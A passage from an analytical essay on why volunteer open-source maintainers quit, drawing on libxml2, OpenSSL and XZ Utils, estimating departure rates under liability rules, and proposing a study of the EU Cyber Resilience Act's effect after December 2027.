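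Mike Hoye suggested a milder response that other maintainers could copy. A project would publish "maintenance terms" stating that it promises no response times and no particular handling of security reports. The terms would add little legally to the disclaimer in an open licence, but they are meant to help volunteers say no to a large company without feeling that they have failed their users.

By mid-September Wellnhofer was planning to leave libxml2 too. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reports that a notice then added to the project's files warned of known security problems and called it "foolish" to use the library on untrusted data. Thousands of packages depended on libxml2, and Linuxiac considered it practically impossible to replace soon. The remaining options were to find a new maintainer, continue the code under another name, or have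 each Linux distribution write its own fixes.

Wellnhofer complained about workload, money and the behaviour of companies, not legal liability. His return in 2022 is particularly informative because the person and the library stayed the same, and a donation that was tiny by the standards of the companies using libxml2 was enough to bring him back.

OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, faced far more scrutiny than libxml2 but kept going, and it had more help after its crisis. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies responded with a fund at the Linux Foundation that paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

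The OpenSSL case alone can't show that money made the difference, because the project was also famous by then. Few volunteers can expect a dozen large companies to help them. But the exhausted volunteer who maintained XZ Utils faced demands for faster work and got help only from an attacker, and that contrast also fits the explanation that money made the difference.

### Above or below the break-even

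No volunteer has yet faced a fine or a claim under the CRA, so any estimate of how many maintainers would quit because of a legal duty has to come from these less direct sources.

We can't use the well-known departures to estimate how often maintainers leave. Journalists wrote about atomicwrites and libxml2 because their maintainers left, but nobody reports on a maintainer who sets up a second login step and keeps working. The two departures also did very different amounts of damage, because a few lines of standard Python could replace much of atomicwrites, while libxml2 had no obvious substitute. If every firm could switch for $5,000, the break-even in the earlier example would be 59%, so hundreds of departures like the one from atomicwrites might cost less than a few like the one from libxml2.

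The departure rate implied by the Linux Foundation survey could be above or below 4.9%, depending on how many respondents leave. If half of the 6% who were thinking about reducing or stopping their work left completely, and nobody else did, the rate would be 3%. If one in ten of the 22% who were concerned also left, it would be 5.2%. The survey also counts people, while the calculation concerns components, and a library with three maintainers can survive the loss of one.

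Based on evidence from PyPI and GitHub, the share of maintainers who withdraw over small duties is below the break-even point, probably far below it. For example, a rule requiring maintainers to publish a security contact would be unlikely to drive away one in 20.

The duty in the calculation was much heavier. Checking the component cost $100,000, which is 2,000 hours at $50 an hour, or about a year of full-time work. Wellnhofer found several hours a week unsustainable, and five hours a week is only about 260 hours a year. Some volunteers were thinking of doing less because of a law, even though it exempts them. If the law made unpaid maintainers do 2,000 hours of checking and pay for what they missed, far more than 4.9% would very probably stop.

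That is a judgement about an untried rule. A lenient version of Choi's proposal, under which volunteers would be liable only for gross negligence, would take much less of their time, and the evidence doesn't place it clearly on either side. Volunteers' fear of being sued might matter more than the small chance of a lawsuit.

### A comparison around December 2027

The CRA will soon provide a better test. From 11 December 2027, individuals who sell a version of their library will have a manufacturer's duties, while those who publish similar libraries and only accept donations will not. Researchers could match projects from the two groups by downloads, age and number of maintainers, then count how many in each group lose their maintainer in the year before that date and the year after.

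Suppose the share rises from 4% to 11% among those who sell, and from 4% to 6% among those who don't. AI-written reports and ordinary exhaustion affect both groups, so the two-point rise in the second group is a rough measure of their effect. Subtracting it from the seven-point rise in the first group leaves five points that the law may have caused. With 2,000 projects in each group, the margin of error would be about two points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a five-point effect from a one-point or ten-point effect.

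Comparing European maintainers with American ones would work less well, because the CRA applies to anyone who supplies the EU market, wherever they live. Researchers would also have to count people who stop charging but keep publishing, since they shed the duties while their libraries remain available. Some maintainers may leave early, so the count should start before the Commission published its final guidance in July 2026. Researchers can go back that far because registries keep dated records of releases.

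People who sell software have an income to protect and can raise prices to cover the extra work. If many of them leave anyway, unpaid volunteers with the same duties would probably leave at a higher rate.
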